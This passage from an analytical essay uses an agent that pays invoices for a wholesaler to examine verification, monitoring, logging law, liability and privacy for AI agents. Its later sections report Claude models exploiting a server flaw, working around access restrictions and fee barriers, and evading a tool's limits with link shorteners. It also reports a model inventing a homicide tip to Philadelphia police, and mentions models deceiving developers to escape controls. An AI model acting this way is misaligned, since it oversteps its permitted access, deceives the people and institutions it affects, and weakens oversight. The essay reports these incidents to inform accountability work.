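If each of the agent's 212 payments in March counts as a step and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this guarantees only about 81% for the month. A 99% guarantee requires the model to be wrong at most once in about 21,000 payments. The wholesaler would need more than eight years to make that many, so it could hardly establish such a low error rate from its own records.

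They also argue that an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan. Accidents such as the label orders don't require accurate prediction.

A stronger reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a machine's temperature is 43 degrees, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 is correct and may be precise enough for the verifier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies this idea to viruses. Researchers would check whether any protein from the virus could help it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole human body. If none could, the virus would count as harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable.

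Some bounds of this kind are both feasible and useful, so a critic responding to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes too far in calling that claim "risible". For example, a limit of 20,000 euros a month on the agent's spending is useful, and it holds whatever customers do, provided the bank enforces it. A guarantee that the agent will not buy anything that fails to sell would require a model of those customers. The virus test is closer to this second case, because it depends on its designers knowing every way a virus can enter a cell, an assumption that researchers can test but can't prove mathematically.

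*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on what individual people do. It does not present the approach as a way to make chatbots safe. Another critic, replying to the paper, asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, and the paper doesn't contain one. This is a practical problem for the wholesaler, because an agent that can write a persuasive email may talk an employee into changing the rules.

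A company can also prepare for the model being wrong. A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more cautious system if the two diverge. If the model predicted that stocks of labels would fall but the warehouse filled up, the monitor could stop further orders. The verifier then only has to prove that the cautious system can still recover from whatever the agent does next, which is easier than proving that each action is wise. The wholesaler could get similar protection by letting the agent order only returnable goods.

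### What the research has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme, launched by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its original aims were to show that AI could manage critical systems under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a gatekeeper, but its plans have since changed considerably.

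In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected. The programme therefore cancelled its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that it moved £18 million from that plan to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

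ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and is working with companies to test applications. This is useful preparation, but it is far from a proof that an AI system can run a supply chain safely.

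The programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity, where the evidence is better. In an earlier US military research programme, HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. Writing the proofs for such software used to take too much work to be practical for most large systems, and Ammann expects AI to change that. She adds that people will then have to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully, because the proofs will depend on them.

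Security suits proof because its rules are often easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

Verification mostly prevents harms that somebody can describe exactly in advance and that a gate can stop. For the wholesaler, these include payments to strangers, payments above the limit and second payments for the same invoice. Verification can also limit harms that nobody foresaw. With a monthly budget of 20,000 euros, the agent could have paid for only four of the ten label orders. If the agent had also been limited to goods returnable within 30 days, the wholesaler could have sent back most of those 160 cartons, provided somebody noticed them in time.

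## What regulators, courts and auditors can conclude

The wholesaler now wants someone to pay for the label rolls it can't sell. Its auditor can show which key signed each order, which program ran and which rule the gate applied. But the receipts don't contain the rights and duties that determine whether anyone is liable for the loss.

### What accountability adds to evidence

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability for an agent's payments therefore requires somebody who is entitled to see the record, able to judge it and empowered to act on it.

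Cryptography mostly supplies a record worth examining. It contributes less to giving auditors access, judging the agent's actions and remedying faults. Encryption can ensure that only the auditor reads a receipt, but a contract or a law has to entitle her to the key. She can recompute whether an order was below 5,000 euros, but she needs to know the label trade to judge whether 40 cartons was reasonable. If she finds a fault, the wholesaler can revoke the agent's credential and the bank will refuse the next order, but only a settlement or a court can make the software company refund 48,000 euros.

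The small supplier whose invoices the agent always pays on the last permitted day is worse off still. It can prove when each payment arrived, but it has no right to see the wholesaler's payment policy and nobody to complain to.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs, but they apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that pays invoices is normally in neither group, so the wholesaler's auditor could not rely on these rules.

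Three articles matter most:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
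- Article 26 places the same six-month duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, and requires it to monitor how the system operates.

None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates.

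A system already on the market by the cutoff date that applies to it stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A hash of the agent's model and tools could show the day something changed, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the change was significant.

The EU AI Act requires a log but not a tamper-evident one, so a text file that the operator can edit could satisfy the wording of Article 12. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised third parties, which doesn't cover an operator that rewrites its own log. Authorities can demand the logs and fine a company that gives them misleading information, but the threat of a fine is weak if nobody can detect the rewriting.

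Outside verification is also limited. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, and an authority may investigate later.

### Frontier laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable models, not the businesses that build agents with them. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes the New York and California duties in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

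| Law | In force | Reports of critical safety incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two laws | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the only regular outside check among these duties, and none of the three laws requires hash chains, transparency logs or any other tamper-evident record. An auditor in Illinois may therefore have to rely on files the developer could have edited.

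The reporting duties also start at a high threshold. California's critical safety incidents include certain events that cause death or injury, such as a loss of control over a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A payment of 4,800 euros to a criminal and the ten label orders are both far below this threshold.

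California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer that rarely checks its logs can take months to discover an incident and still report it on time.

### Official standards

Standards could specify what the laws leave open. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. NIST asked, among other things, how agents could keep tamper-proof, verifiable logs of their actions and how to trace an action back to the person who authorised it. These are the right questions for the wholesaler, but a concept paper imposes no duties, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.

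The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been drafting a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies began voting on a draft in 2025. The draft covers the logging capabilities an AI system should have and a common way to describe logged events. A common description would let an auditor read logs from different suppliers without learning each one's format, but it wouldn't help the auditor determine whether an entry is true.

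Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act, according to Data Protection Report. If the logging standard required an outside copy of each day's root, many companies would probably keep one, although Article 12 doesn't mention it. The IETF's proposal on auditing agents is at an earlier stage.

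### A false tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic's own tests showed in 2026 how long an action can go unnoticed even when both sides have a record of it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real systems. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool that fetches web pages.

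Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote in the form that it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

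The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the incident. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. The false tip probably isn't a critical safety incident under California's law anyway, since it injured nobody.

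The police also had a record of the tip, which they found in the website's files, marked as spam, after Anthropic contacted them. They confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. Signed receipts from each side, with matching hashes, would have made both records harder to alter, but nobody wanted to alter them. Until late September, nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip, and the police had no reason to look for it.

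Reading the record is hard, as an earlier search shows. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 *transcripts*, the stored records of what a model read, wrote and did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

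Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, would have lost this evidence by August.

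Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 85 working years, so the company had little choice but to use a model. But an outside auditor would want to know how often Claude misses misconduct by other versions of Claude, and to test the first scan on some of the roughly 472 million transcripts it did not flag.

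The wholesaler's 212 payments a month are easier to read, but somebody still has to read them. The contract with the operator could require a person to review every refused order and every change of bank account within one working day. The reviewer could sign each review, which would prove that she had opened the case but not that she had understood it.

### Liability

Flanagan suggests that the most compelling reason to identify an agent is to help determine who is liable when something goes wrong. For instance, an agent booking travel might exceed the customer's budget, buy something the customer had forbidden or disclose confidential information. A signature helps by connecting the action to the holder of a key, but fault depends on what that person or company had a duty to do and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

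Under Article 72 of the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that somebody used the customer's payment credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it or was grossly negligent. The wholesaler's contract may exclude this article, however, because banks and business customers can agree that it doesn't apply to them.

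Even if everyone agrees on the facts of the email from the false supplier 17, they can still dispute who is liable. The wholesaler signed a mandate that identified suppliers by number only. The software company let the agent change a bank account because of an email. The bank carried out a valid order. A court would look at what each party had promised in its contracts and what duty of care it owed the others.

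Some American courts compare the cost of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \cdot L .$$

Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs 5 euros of an employee's time, and one in 200 emails about a new bank account is fraudulent. The expected loss is then $4{,}800 / 200 = 24$ euros, so someone should have called. The log can help to estimate $P$ because it contains past account changes. It can also show that the operator had received a warning about such emails. Researchers have published many successful attacks of this kind, so an operator would find it hard to argue in 2026 that one was unforeseeable.

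In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, a customer had a screenshot of the airline's chatbot wrongly telling him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal therefore had a clear record of what the AI system had done. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate.

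Courts can also count a missing record against the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives developers a reason to keep good logs even where no law requires them. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler recover 4,800 euros.

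### What the records reveal about people

A record detailed enough to settle liability also describes the people who work with the agent. The wholesaler's log contains the name of the employee who approves payments and the time of each approval. Her manager could use those times to measure how fast she works.

The exposure can be much greater for private individuals. Flanagan imagines somebody who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. These instructions reveal much more than a list of the airline websites she visited would. Services could also use a permanent agent identifier to combine what they know about her.

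Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The agent could therefore use a different key with each service. To add up the agent's spending across services, an auditor would then need a protected list that connects the keys, and whoever kept that list could identify the person who granted the authority.

Append-only logs can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. For example, the wholesaler can keep an invoice that tax law requires it to retain, even if a supplier's employee asks for its deletion. When no exception applies, the operator has to delete the data, even though the log is designed to prevent deletion.

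Commitments solve part of this problem. The operator can log only a commitment to each record and store the record and its random number elsewhere. To erase the record, the operator deletes both. The log still verifies, and nobody can find the record by guessing without the random number. The time of the entry and any identifier stored with it remain, and the operator can't erase copies that other people already have. Whether the remaining commitment still counts as personal data depends on whether anyone can reasonably connect it to a person.

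Erasure also destroys evidence. An operator that wanted to hide a payment of 5,800 euros could claim somebody had asked it to delete the record. The log should therefore contain a signed entry for each deletion, with the date and legal reason, and the auditor should be able to compare these entries with the deletion requests.

*Selective disclosure* reveals part of a record. The operator commits to each field separately, with its own random number $r_j$,

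$$c_j = H(r_j, \text{name}_j, \text{value}_j),$$

and signs the list of commitments. To show an insurer the amount and the payee, it reveals those two values with their random numbers and keeps the employee's name hidden. The insurer has to choose the fields, because an operator allowed to choose could hide the one that showed a missing approval.

### Who decides what counts as verified

If banks start to require receipts from recognised logs, attestations from recognised chips and policies in a recognised format, whoever decides which ones are recognised gains a lot of power. A small software company might be unable to sell a safe agent because it runs on unusual hardware. Whoever writes the policy also decides whose interests the gate protects. The wholesaler's gate protects the wholesaler's money, so even a perfect proof that the agent obeyed it does not help a supplier waiting to be paid.

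Browsers already have this kind of power over websites. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority, after a series of compliance failures. Most websites need to be reachable in Chrome, so Google's decision alone made Entrust's new certificates nearly useless to them.

Defenders of verification can reply that an operator who alone keeps the log already has more power than this. A public registry leaves evidence of its own conduct, such as roots that anybody can compare, and companies can use several registries at once. The Entrust case partly supports this reply, because Google based its decision on incidents that outsiders could look up and discuss.

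The reply works well against a registry that secretly alters records, but less well against one that openly applies an unfair admission rule. If the rule is published, a rejected company can see why it was rejected but can't change the decision. To challenge it, the company needs published criteria, a right to an independent appeal and, if one registry dominates the market, competition law.

### Operators who do not take part

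A verification scheme produces evidence only about those who join it. Suppose 80% of agents' payments come from operators that issue receipts, and 0.1% of these payments break a rule. Among the other 20%, the rate is 5%. An auditor who sees only the receipts would report 0.1%, while the true rate is

$$0.8 \cdot 0.1\% + 0.2 \cdot 5\% = 1.08\% ,$$

nearly eleven times as high. The gap could also be smaller, since an operator may stay out because of the cost rather than because it has something to hide, but the receipts can't tell the auditor which is the case.

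The laws leave out many of the same operators. New York's reporting duties apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They don't cover a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, and he has no reason to issue receipts about himself.

The services that agents use can pressure operators to join the scheme. If the bank refuses every order from the wholesaler's account that lacks a valid credential and receipt, an operator outside the scheme can't make the payment. Insurers could refuse to cover agents without independent logs, and large customers could require such logs in their contracts.

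This doesn't work for services that have to be open to everyone. A police tip form accepts messages from strangers, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. If an agent doesn't identify itself, its tip can look exactly like a message from a person. The police could reject any tip without proof that a human wrote it, but witnesses would then have to prove something about themselves before reporting a murder, and some would decide not to report it.
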